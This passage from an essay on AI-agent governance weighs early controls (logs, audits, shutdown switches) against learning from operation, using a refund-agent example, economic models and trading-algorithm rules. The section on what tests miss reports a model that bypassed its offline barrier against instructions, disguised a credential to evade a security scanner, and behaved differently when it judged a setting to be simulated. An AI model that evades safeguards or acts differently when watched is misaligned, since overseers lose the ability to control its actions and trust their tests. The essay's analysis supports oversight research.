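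False alarms create continuing work. The tool that Nian and colleagues tested wrongly stopped 1.2% of harmless actions. At ten refunds a minute, day and night, that rate would hold up about 173 valid refunds a day. Someone has to review them, and a person who releases that many harmless refunds every day will soon stop looking closely. Real warnings can then go unheeded, as Knight's 97 emails did.

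A false alarm does much more harm when it stops a whole model, because every customer loses access, as happened when Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026. Perez wants any stopping regime to weigh the risk of stopping too much as well as the risk of stopping too little. Narrow controls reduce the harm from a false alarm. If the shoe firm can suspend payments to one account, it can act on weaker evidence than if it can only stop every refund.

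Finally, fixed costs favour large firms. A monitoring team costs less per agent for a company with a thousand agents than for a company with one. The Kill Switch Act addresses this by exempting firms below its revenue threshold and models that cost $100 million or less in computing to develop, but this leaves the customers of exempt small firms without the Act's protection. The Act also requires the government to consider the burden on small businesses when it updates the definitions of exempt firms and models.

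Parliament faced the same complaint in 1889, when an Irish MP proposed amendments "in the interests of weak companies", as Hansard records. The Act helped poor railways borrow for brakes by letting companies issue debt that could rank ahead of their existing debts. For agents, it is cheaper for suppliers to build in the safeguards, as Replit did when it separated its databases automatically for its users. If platforms and model suppliers do the same with logs, limits and switches, a small firm mainly has to decide who reads the alerts and who may stop the agent.

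### Which agents the argument covers

The premises give different results for different agents:

| Agent | Can it outrun its supervisors? | Could it do large, permanent harm? | What would be hard to add later? | What is worth having first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts meeting notes that one manager reads, and can send nothing | No | Hardly | Records of past work | A basic log and a way to switch it off |
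| Pays ten refunds a minute | Yes | Some, mainly through leaked customer data | Records, and staff who can take over | Alerts, payment limits and a tested switch |
| Writes code and can delete the live database | Yes, within seconds | Yes, if it can also reach the backups | Records | Confirmation steps and protected backups, before a switch |
| A capable model that runs thousands of firms' agents | Yes | Yes | Records, trained dispositions and fallbacks for dependent users | All of these, with tests before each increase in access |

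Only the claim about records holds for every agent, and the note-taking agent needs so few records that its owner could reasonably keep only the drafts. The claim about speed applies once an agent acts without waiting for approval, and the claim about permanence depends on what the agent can access. The cost premise holds for almost every agent when the mechanism is a log, a spending limit or a named person with authority to stop the agent, because these are cheap. It holds for drills, round-the-clock monitoring and repeated testing only where a failure could be large.

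The shoe firm's refund agent needs its controls in place before deployment mainly because it works fast. If the firm limited the agent to ten refunds a day and had a clerk approve each one, it could safely postpone the drill, but not the log.

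## The argument that early rules delay learning from operation

Parliament could list five conditions for a good train brake because engineers had already tried brakes on moving trains. Opponents of early rules for AI agents think that nobody yet has the equivalent experience. At its most persuasive, their argument runs as follows:

1. The failures that matter appear only in real use.
2. Controls that people design before then aim at the wrong failures.
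3. Once people have adopted these controls, they are hard to change.
4. Delay has victims too, because some people go without the benefits in the meantime.

Therefore governance should follow operation.

The argument depends heavily on the third premise, because a firm or government that could easily replace a mistaken control would lose little by adopting one early. The fourth premise is the reason developers shouldn't just keep agents in the laboratory until they understand them.

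### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge set out the best-known version of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control "has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling (2018) quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

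Both sides can use this dilemma. Opponents of early rules emphasise how little is known at the start, while supporters of the precedence claim emphasise how much harder change becomes later. In its first week, the shoe firm could easily rearrange its refund process, but it does not know that the agent will refund express delivery. A year later it knows, but its clerks have left and its customers expect instant refunds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that little is known early on because new technologies are still changing. Their effects become evident only as people deploy them, scale them up and build them into social and economic life.

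Collingridge did not conclude that governments should wait. He wanted people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could correct, and Genus and Stirling describe several ways he proposed to do this:

- Prefer technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply.
- Keep alternatives available, so that nobody depends on a single technology.
- When the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown, choose options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money.
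- Proceed in small steps, and avoid decisions that nobody can take in small steps.

He also listed warning signs that a technology will be hard to correct: long build times, large units, high capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power and the space shuttle. By these standards, a single refund agent is easy to correct, since the firm can reword its instructions in minutes. The underlying model would be harder to correct, since it is expensive to train and runs in specialised data centres, and thousands of firms may depend on it.

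Collingridge's remedy therefore requires work at the start, such as keeping a few refund clerks in case the agent fails. He would probably have distrusted detailed rules for an unfamiliar technology, but he would also have objected to running it in a way that made mistakes expensive to correct.

### Wildavsky on trial and error

In April 1979, within days of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote to the magazine *American Scientist* to defend his thesis that avoiding all risk is the greatest risk of all. In the letter, *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), he attacked the principle that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against mistakes. He argued that anyone who must know how an action will turn out before taking it can never do anything new, and that the steam engine would have failed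 that test.

Wildavsky thought that technologies become safe because people correct their errors over time. The first models are rarely reliable, and people who make fewer trials have fewer mistakes to learn from. Trying to prove that no harm will occur is also very expensive, because it means ruling out one hypothetical danger after another. Small organisations cannot afford this, so a few large ones take over. These tend to respond to the unexpected in the same way, which makes the failure much larger if that response is wrong.

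In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Aaron Wildavsky compared two strategies for dealing with harm. Anticipation means preventing harm before it occurs, and resilience means being able to overcome it afterwards. He thought resilience was usually better, but he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He wrote that relying on resilience alone would overload people's capacity to respond, and he favored guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous harms.

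Trial and error works well when the errors are small and someone notices them. If the shoe firm's agent pays three refunds twice in its first week, the firm learns that it needs an alert for double payments. It would learn the same thing if the agent paid 30,000 refunds twice in half an hour, but it would lose ten thousand times as much money. Wildavsky's argument therefore supports starting small, but not learning about an agent by running it at full volume.

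### Permissionless innovation and iterative deployment

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) argues that governments should by default allow trial and error with new technologies and deal with any problems later. He would require people who want to restrict a technology in advance to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which developers must first prove that their inventions are harmless. One of his examples of excessive caution is a 2013 order from the US Food and Drug Administration that stopped 23andMe from marketing health information with its $99 home genetic test.

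Thierer accepts that some precaution may be necessary, provided that a rigorous benefit-cost analysis supports it in each case. A payment limit on a refund agent would easily pass that test. He mainly objects to making inventors ask officials for permission. A law could require a working off-switch without doing that, but not if an inspector had to approve the switch before each release. His view therefore conflicts much more with the stronger versions of the precedence claim, which call for outside certification, than with the weaker ones.

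OpenAI applies a similar idea to its own products through iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and using the lessons from each to make the next safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected a sudden leap to very powerful AI, so it treated its early models with great caution and initially withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse before releasing it in 2019. OpenAI now expects continuous progress and believes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

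This reasoning holds only if each system resembles the last one closely enough for the lessons to carry over. OpenAI itself warns that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive. In 2026, one of its models turned out to differ substantially from earlier ones.

### What tests miss

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods and that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI's staff began to use it internally, under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way past it.

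In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them to a public website. It took about an hour to find a weakness in the barrier meant to keep it offline. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a credential to reach other systems' private solutions, so the model disguised the credential and carried on. OpenAI observes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the steps together produce a result nobody would have approved.

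An agent can also do well in one workplace and badly in the next. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its offices. At first the agent lost money, partly by selling novelty metal cubes below cost. It did much better there months later, with improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive. But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

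Tests are also less informative when a model detects that it is being tested. It may behave better because it infers that someone is watching, or worse because it infers that nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's simulation of the UK AI Security Institute's incident, two newer models took the harmful action only after their output described their surroundings as simulated.

Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 1% of the cases it recognises as tests and 10% of those it takes to be real. If it recognises 80% of tests, the firm will measure a failure rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, but the rate in real use will be 10%. Running more tests of the same kind will make the firm's estimate more precise but will not correct this gap.

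This supports a weaker version of the first premise, that no fixed set of tests can reveal every important failure. The stronger version, that such failures appear only in real use, is false. OpenAI's model posted its contest results during an evaluation of its abilities, so tests can expose this kind of behaviour if they are long and realistic enough. Failures can also go unnoticed in real use, as Birch's refunds of express delivery did, so people learn from operation only if they have a way to see what happened.

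### Controls that aim at the wrong failures

OpenAI's early experience supports the second premise. In June 2020 it began letting outside developers build products on its models. After two years, it reported that people often misused the models in ways other than those it had feared most.

The European Union's AI Act had a similar problem. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before agents were in wide use, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that its performance measures, such as accuracy and consistency, suit agents badly. For example, an agent running a vending machine can charge every customer exactly the price it quoted and still ruin the business by quoting prices below cost.

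Requiring a person to approve every action is another control that suited earlier systems better. When AI only made recommendations, people could review each one before acting on it. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that this approach fails with agents because each approval adds delay and the approval system becomes a single point of failure. Teams then quietly bypass the controls to keep working.

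Suppose each refund at the shoe firm takes five actions and a clerk needs 30 seconds to check each action. At ten refunds a minute, the agent takes 50 actions a minute, so the firm needs 25 clerks on duty. To staff those positions around the clock, it would have to employ about 105 people working 40 hours a week. If clerks instead made one 30-second check on each refund above $100, and one refund in twenty was that large, one clerk on duty would be busy a quarter of the time.

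O'Reilly's article recommends this kind of selective control, in which routine actions proceed within limits approved beforehand, while actions that are irreversible or affect outsiders wait for a decision. The article offers engineering experience rather than measurements, so it does not show how many harmful actions would get through. Under its proposal, the firm would still watch routine actions continuously and be able to withdraw the agent's permissions at any time, so it would need a log and a way to stop the agent from the first day.

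The second premise is strongest against controls that target one particular failure. An alert for two payments on the same order will not catch a refund of the wrong delivery charge. But a cap on the total the agent can pay in a day limits the loss from double payments, fraud and faults that nobody has thought of. Similarly, a protected backup can restore deleted data whatever caused the deletion. People can design these general controls well without knowing how an agent will fail.

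### Rules that are hard to change

If governments require the method that experts currently consider safest, people might never try alternatives that could improve on it. Wildavsky made this argument about medicine and product design, according to the website Contemporary Thinkers.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software. Officials feared that encryption would help criminals hide their messages, so they limited exports and proposed guaranteed government access to encrypted messages. Courts and the executive branch eventually lifted these restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption. The government corrected its mistake, but only after a long dispute that delayed a technology people needed.

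CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article, compares the shutdown bill to the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while letting the government read them. Within a year, researchers found a serious flaw that let others exploit the government's access. The article argues that a compulsory off-switch would likewise give attackers something to exploit in systems that run banks and power grids, and that foreign governments would avoid American agents that Washington could turn off.

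The comparison is weaker than it appears. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already stop it, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, and rejecting the bill would not remove that ability. The bill would require companies to maintain this ability and let the government order its use. An attacker might forge such an order, so companies would need a secure way to verify it.

The critics object to this control, but they would replace it with others that developers must also prepare before release. CyberScoop's article recommends that Congress require adversarial testing, strengthen security requirements and set clear rules on liability. In the Washington Examiner, a group of lawyers and technologists call for rigorous testing, security by design and resilience.

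Waiting does not guarantee better rules. A Lawfare article replying to critics of state AI laws such as New York's RAISE Act argues that if these laws fail, the likely result is a worse law or none. Habits can also be as hard to change as laws, as Birch's promise of instant refunds illustrates.

The third premise applies much more to some controls than to others. The shoe firm can change a payment limit in minutes and an alert in an afternoon, but a statute may take years to amend. The difficulty of changing laws is therefore a reason to keep technical details out of them, but not for the shoe firm to postpone its own controls.

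### The people who go without

Reason, a libertarian magazine, illustrates the harm of delay with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. AlphaFold cut the time for a prediction from years to hours and, according to the article, reduces the cost of early drug discovery by 30% to 70%. The article quotes Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, who says AlphaFold exists because researchers were free to release imperfect models and improve them.

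Delaying such a system would harm patients who never learn that a drug could have reached them sooner. Regulators have a reason to underestimate this harm, because the public blames them for accidents but rarely notices benefits that fail to arrive. Wildavsky made the related point that expensive safety measures raise prices, which poor people are least able to afford.

But AlphaFold does not send money or delete databases, so requiring agents to have a log and an off-switch would hardly have affected it. The article opposes a different kind of rule, a bill that would make developers strictly liable for "unreasonably dangerous" AI. The harm from delay depends on what a rule requires, so delay is a strong objection to a three-year approval process but a very weak one to a spending limit.

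People are also harmed while society learns from accidents. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that societies eventually coped with internet worms by improving their software rather than restricting computers. But they recall that teenagers could once bring down major shopping sites and search engines, and they concede that government action might plausibly have reduced the harm.

### Why learning requires the mechanisms

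The main reply to the argument is that people can't learn from operation without feedback, audit and shutdown mechanisms. OpenAI's handling of its long-running model shows why:

1. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access and monitored the model's work.
2. When it found unwanted behaviour, it paused access.
3. It turned the recorded failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks.
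4. It built a monitor that examines the whole course of a session, and can pause the session and alert the user.
5. It replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, then restored limited access.

OpenAI needed records to turn the failures into tests, and it needed a way to pause the model to stop the failures while engineers studied them. Because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, the company itself wants to combine testing before deployment with monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause the model or return to an earlier version.

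OpenAI reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions in the replays, and that those they missed had low severity. The evidence is limited because OpenAI replayed only a small set of cases and judged the severity itself. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it did no damage because it timed out.

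The lessons also came too late for some purposes. OpenAI quickly withdrew the contest entry that its model had published, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-breaking entries. This did no obvious harm, but if the model had leaked customer records, OpenAI could not have recalled those either. OpenAI also had not applied the lessons to the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in that same month.

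*AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that regulating AI mainly by assessing its risks in advance works poorly, because those risks are so hard to determine before deployment. It favors resilience, which it defines as taking action before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. It also recommends auditing, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and designs that make actions reversible. These are largely the mechanisms that supporters of the precedence claim want.

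They admit in their later essay that governments have invested too little in resilience. This weakens the case for relying on it, because a policy of resilience amounts to letting the harm happen if nobody has paid for the monitoring or prepared the fallback.

The argument for learning from operation is therefore much stronger against prescriptive rules than against these mechanisms. A prescriptive rule fixes in advance how a firm must build or use an agent. A rule that requires a mechanism leaves those choices open, but makes the firm able to observe, correct and stop what it has built. The difference shows when the shoe firm learns something unexpected:

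| Prescriptive rule | Rule that requires a mechanism | What the firm learns | What each rule lets it do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk must approve every refund | The firm must be able to detect faults and stop payments | Clerks approve most faulty refunds | The first forces it to keep the weak check; the second lets it replace the check |
| The agent must pass a fixed set of fifty complaints | The firm must add each new kind of failure to its tests | The agent fails with trade customers, whom the fifty complaints leave out | The first lets it continue; the second makes it test for the fault |
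| The firm must use a particular version of the model | The firm must record which version handled each refund | A newer version makes fewer mistakes | The first prevents an upgrade; the second helps it compare the two |

### The guesses inside a mechanism

Opponents reasonably reply that anyone who builds a mechanism must decide what to record, what should trigger a stop and who may order one, and that each decision depends on a guess about how agents will fail. A law that requires the mechanism may make those guesses permanent.

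The Kill Switch Act contains many such guesses. The government could order a shutdown after unintended behaviour caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. If every shop that used the same refund agent lost $582,000 overnight, as the unprepared shoe firm did, the fault would have to hit 172 shops to reach the $100 million threshold. Other triggers have no minimum loss. They include interference with an instruction to shut down and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Lawyers could argue over whether the double payments met that definition.

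Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether to order a shutdown, acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency after consulting two other senior officials. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and its request would fail if it received no answer within five days. These deadlines make sense only if a mistaken shutdown lasting several days does less harm than a delay in stopping a dangerous model. That may be true when a model is attacking a power grid, but the mistaken shutdown could do more harm when the model helps to run the grid.

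The bill would let officials correct some of these guesses. Every year they would have to update the definitions of the companies and technology it covers, and renew the rule on what companies must be able to shut down. But the incident thresholds and the exemption for structured testing, which CyberScoop's article also criticises, are in the statute itself, so Congress would have to change them.

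Wrong guesses are still easier to discover and correct in mechanisms than in prescriptive rules. If the shoe firm's log omits the delivery charge, the firm can add it once someone looks for it and finds it missing. But if a law forbids agents to issue refunds at all, nobody will find out whether they could have done so safely. Lawmakers can reduce the risk further by putting the duty to have a working mechanism in the statute and the technical details in rules that expire unless renewed.

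The people who can improve a flexible rule can also weaken it. OpenAI sensibly builds regular revision into its Preparedness Framework, the document that guides its decisions about severe risks, so that outdated safety methods do not become fixed. But the company writes the framework for itself. Outsiders need to see the evidence for a revision to judge whether it reflects experience or commercial pressure, and that requires an audit mechanism.

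### When each side is right

Four features of an agent's work determine how far its owner can rely on learning from mistakes:

| Feature | Learning from mistakes is reasonable if | Mechanisms must work first if |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | People can undo the mistakes at low cost | Some mistakes could cause large, permanent harm |
| Speed | People can notice one mistake and respond before many more follow | Harm grows faster than people can respond |
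| Visibility | Victims notice the harm and can trace its cause | The harm is hidden, or nobody can tell what caused it |
| Consent | Those at risk agreed to take part and can leave | Strangers bear the risk |

Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples show why it matters whether harm is visible. They argue that safety has helped self-driving car companies succeed. Waymo, which had a strong reputation for safety, moved ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. When a car hits someone, people can usually identify the cause. Social media companies faced much less pressure, because even researchers disagree about which harms their recommendation systems caused. A wrongly refused refund falls between the two. The customer knows about the refusal, but only the firm can see that the agent has refused hundreds of similar claims.

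In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor found the slow adoption of AI for consequential tasks reassuring, but acknowledged that regulators might intervene too late if adoption became rapid. They also expected organisations to give an AI system important work only after it had proved reliable in less critical work. The deletion of PocketOS's database suggests that firms do not always take such care.

Advocates of trial and error discuss consent less than its other features. The think tank AEI, applying Wildavsky's ideas to AI, argues that if a system's parts never face risks, the whole cannot adapt to new dangers. But the parts here are people and companies, and the benefits of adaptation may go to someone else. Hugging Face, for example, did not consent to helping OpenAI discover what OpenAI's agents could do. Collingridge's work has the same gap. Genus and Stirling note that he never explained how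 to identify the people a technology affects or give them a say. The shoe firm can do both on a small scale by inviting fifty customers to take part in its pilot and letting any of them choose a clerk instead.

Anthropic's office vending machine met all four conditions for learning from mistakes. It sold snacks slowly to the company's own employees, and the company could easily afford the losses. Even so, Anthropic needed the machine's accounts to find out that it was losing money.

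## Releasing in stages and calculating when to start

Supporters and opponents of early rules mostly agree that an agent should begin with little work and take on more as it proves reliable. A firm still has to decide how much evidence it needs before each increase, and whether to delay the agent's first work until its controls are ready. It can partly answer both questions by calculation.

### What a clean test can show

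Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that n runs in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the failure rate were higher than that, the test would probably have shown at least one failure. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that:

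**after n runs without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n**

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication from an operation. The rule works for samples larger than 30.

After 10,000 clean runs, the limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. For an agent that makes a million runs a day, this still allows 300 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need three million clean runs. If the refund agent handles all fifty of the shoe firm's invented complaints correctly, its failure rate could still be as high as 6%, which at ten refunds a minute would mean 864 wrong refunds a day.

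Both sides of the debate can use this result. Most firms can't invent three million realistic cases, so they will get most of their evidence from real work. But until they have that evidence, they can't rule out hundreds of failures a day, so they need to be able to notice and stop them.

The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting their report that there was none. If a firm notices only a share s of its failures, the limit rises to 3/(s × n). Birch's alarms caught a third of its faults, so 10,000 refunds without an alarm would give a limit of 0.09%. A firm with no way to notice faults can't set any limit, however many refunds it has paid.

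The test cases must also resemble the real ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to trigger a harmful response, then projects how the risk grows as a model receives more queries. The experiments covered deployments up to a thousand times as large as the test, but not a change in the kind of query. The paper suggests small beta tests as one way to collect realistic queries.

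A count of clean runs doesn't show how many different situations the agent has met. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, list a formal measure of adequate testing among the field's open problems. They also warn that many failures are visible only in the agent's trajectory, the recorded sequence of its reasoning, tool use and observations, so a run with the right result may still contain a failure.

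### A three-period example

Suppose a firm can use an agent for three periods. A safe agent earns 10 in each period and a harmful one loses 100. The agent is harmful with probability p, and one period of operation reveals which kind it is. The firm doesn't have a shutdown mechanism yet. Its engineers can build one in a single period if they work on nothing else, but they need two if they also have to keep the agent running.

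| Plan | Period one | Period two | Period three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | a | a | b | 2a + b |
| Build the stop first | 0 | a | b | a + b |

Here a is the average value of a period in which the agent runs whichever kind it is, and b is the average value of a period in which the firm can stop an agent it knows to be harmful:

**a = 10(1 − p) − 100p**

**b = 10(1 − p)**

If the firm starts now, it learns after period one whether the agent is harmful, but it has to let a harmful agent run through period two. With a 10% risk, a is −1 and b is 9, so starting now is worth 7 and building the stop first is worth 8. With a 5% risk, starting now is worth 18.5 and building the stop first is worth 14.

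The two plans differ by a, which equals 10 − 110p. Waiting is better exactly when p is greater than 1/11, or about 9.1%, because above that point running the agent while nobody can stop it loses money on average.

The firm may still want to run one period at an expected loss, to find out whether the agent is safe. The plan to build the stop first is worth 20 − 120p, which is positive when p is below 1/6. If p is between 1/11 and 1/6, the firm should build the stop and then run that one period. If p is above 1/6, it shouldn't use the agent.

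Waiting reduces the value in this example only because building the stop takes up a period. If the engineers had finished it while developing the agent, the firm could have started at once with the stop ready, for a value of a + 2b. That is 17 at a 10% risk and 23.5 at a 5% risk, better than either plan in the table. Setting a payment limit or naming a person with authority to stop the agent causes almost no delay, so the case for doing these first doesn't depend on p.

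The firm's decision also depends on who bears the loss. If outsiders suffer nine tenths of the harm, the firm loses only 10 from a harmful period, and a becomes 10 − 20p. A firm that considers only its own profit will then start without a stop unless the risk is above 50%, although the right threshold is still 9.1% when everyone's gains and losses are counted.

The probability p is the chance that the agent has a serious fault at all, which is different from the failure rate that the 3/n rule limits. People have to judge p from tests, similar agents and the agent's access. They will often disagree about whether it is 5% or 10%, and that difference is enough to reverse the answer here.

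### Losses that outlast the agent

Stopping a harmful agent ended the losses in the example, but some harm lasts. Suppose each period with a harmful agent also causes a permanent loss K, perhaps from customers who leave for good. Starting now exposes the firm to one more such period than building the stop first, so the threshold falls to 10/(110 + K):

| Permanent loss from each harmful period | Building the stop first wins if p is above |
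|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% |
| 50 | 6.3% |
| 200 | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% |

The result is different if the whole permanent loss occurs as soon as a harmful agent starts work, for example by publishing the customer database. The loss then occurs under both plans, because under both the operator has to run the agent to learn whether it is harmful. The threshold between the plans stays at 1/11, but both are worth less. With a permanent loss of 200, starting now is worth 30 − 430p and building the stop first is worth 20 − 320p. Starting now is the better plan up to a 7% risk, and above that neither is worth doing.

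This firm should therefore not delay deployment to build the shutdown mechanism, whatever the level of risk. It would do better to spend the time keeping the agent away from the customer database.

### What economists assume about learning

Economists have studied similar decisions since the 1970s, at first to decide when to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that if development may do permanent damage, an efficient policy will generally restrict it to some extent. Anthony Fisher later gave a simpler version of their model. In Fisher (1997), *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, an owner can develop a piece of land now or later but can never restore it. By the second period the owner will know what development is worth. Keeping the land undeveloped until then has an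 option value:

**option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])**

The first term is the average result if the owner decides after learning the facts, and the second is the best average result if the owner decides now. The difference is never negative, for the same reason that an agent in the off-switch game never loses by waiting for a human who knows the answer. The difference exists even if the owner doesn't mind taking risks.

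Suppose the shoe firm is considering dismissing its last trained refund clerks, whom it could not replace. From next year on, the dismissal would be worth 50 if the agent proves reliable, which is 80% likely, and would cost 150 if it doesn't. Dismissing the clerks now is therefore worth an average of 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 150 = 10 from next year on. If the firm waits a year and dismisses them only if the agent proves reliable, the average is 0.8 × 50 = 40. The difference of 30 is the option value of waiting, so the firm should keep the clerks if doing so costs less than 30 this year.

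Waiting has this value only if people learn something in the meantime, as the OECD notes in its guidance on the concept. In Fisher's model, people learn the facts as time passes. But the shoe firm learns little about its agent by leaving it switched off. In the three-period example it learns nothing, and waiting is worthwhile only because the firm uses the time to build something.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) also assumes that people learn about a technology's risks simply as time passes. In the paper's model, a new technology raises growth but may lead to a disaster, and each part of the economy that has adopted it may then be unable to give it up. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, however few people use the technology. The best policy in this model is to adopt slowly at first and faster later.

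In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%. A disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the industries using the technology could not go back to the old one. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated risk falls to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the true values, so these figures are not forecasts.

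They also find that private firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to let low-risk industries adopt freely while the most dangerous ones wait until a set date. In their model, some rule of this kind always improves on doing nothing, though governments need to know roughly which industries are dangerous.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption about learning. In his main model, people discover harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. He compares this with learning in a laboratory, which is how he interprets Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best level of early adoption, compared with a world in which nobody learns anything:

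| Situation | If people learn by using the technology | If people learn in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| They can reverse adoption | Adopt more | No change |
| They can't reverse it, but its expected benefits exceed its expected harm | Adopt less | Adopt less |
| They can't reverse it, and its expected harm exceeds its expected benefits | Adopt more, if the risk isn't too high | No change |

Both models imply holding back a promising technology that nobody can withdraw. They differ most on technologies that people can withdraw. Gans would use these widely and early to find out whether they are harmful, whereas learning in the laboratory gives no such reason to hurry.

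Both assumptions fit agents in part. Testers found in an evaluation that one of OpenAI's models would post its work on a public website against instructions. But Gans points out that harm is hard to predict in a laboratory when it depends on how people respond. If the refund agent pays for split soles without asking for a photograph, customers may start telling one another, and testing the agent on invented complaints would not reveal that. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early adoption may help people learn, and leave the question for future work.

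Feedback, audit and shutdown mechanisms can change which row of the table applies. A tested shutdown switch and a few trained clerks make the refund agent reversible, and a good log lets the firm learn more from each refund. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the expected loss is proportional to the chance that adoption can't be reversed, so anything that reduces this chance justifies faster adoption. Gans recommends investing beforehand in ways to limit harm, as insurance. His model also implies that if people can limit the damage well, they gain less from rushing to discover it.

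### Starting small

The three-period example left out the option that most firms would choose. Suppose the firm runs the agent at a tenth of full volume in period one while its engineers build the stop, and that so small a trial doesn't slow them down. The value of this plan depends on how much the trial reveals:

| Plan | Value at a 5% risk | Value at a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Start now at full volume | 18.5 | 7 |
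| Build the stop first | 14 | 8 |
| Small trial that always reveals a harmful agent | 19.45 | 17.9 |
| Small trial that reveals a harmful agent one time in ten | 14.95 | 8.9 |

If the trial always reveals a harmful agent, it is worth a/10 + 2b, more than either original plan. The last row uses Gans's assumption that the chance of discovery is proportional to use, so nine out of ten harmful agents pass the trial and lose 100 in period two before the firm stops them. The trial is then only slightly better than building the stop first, and at a 5% risk it is worse than starting now.

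A small trial is therefore valuable mainly for what the firm learns from it. The firm can learn more from the same number of refunds by keeping full records, planting faults and including difficult customers such as wholesalers. Some faults will still appear only at high volume, for example if the bank rejects payments because too many arrive at once.

### European rules for trading algorithms

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to introduce new algorithms in stages. Before using a new algorithm, a firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading, and a person designated by senior managers must authorise its use. The firm must also limit the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up, and the number of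 markets it uses. According to the regulation's introduction, these first limits should be cautious, even for an algorithm that has already succeeded in another market.

The firm also needs several working controls:

- **A kill function.** The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and to identify which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client sent each one.
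- **An automatic cut-off.** After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on.
- **Fast alerts.** An alert must appear within five seconds of the event, and someone who doesn't answer to the trader must monitor the trading too.
- **An orderly shutdown.** The firm must be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and must have another way to manage its outstanding orders.

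Knight Capital had no cut-off of this kind on the system that failed in 2012.

The regulation is much less specific about the next stage. Someone must review each material change to the live system, in more depth for larger changes, and substantial changes require further testing. But the rules on initial limits don't specify what evidence justifies raising them, so a firm could do so after 100,000 trades without problems or after a week's wait.

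An algorithm's volume can also grow past the level its tests covered. Once a year, the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. If the shoe firm followed this rule and its agent went from 20 refunds a day to 2,000 within the year, the last test would have covered only 40 a day. The kill function cancels orders that are still waiting, but it can't undo completed trades.

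### Stopping rules in clinical trials

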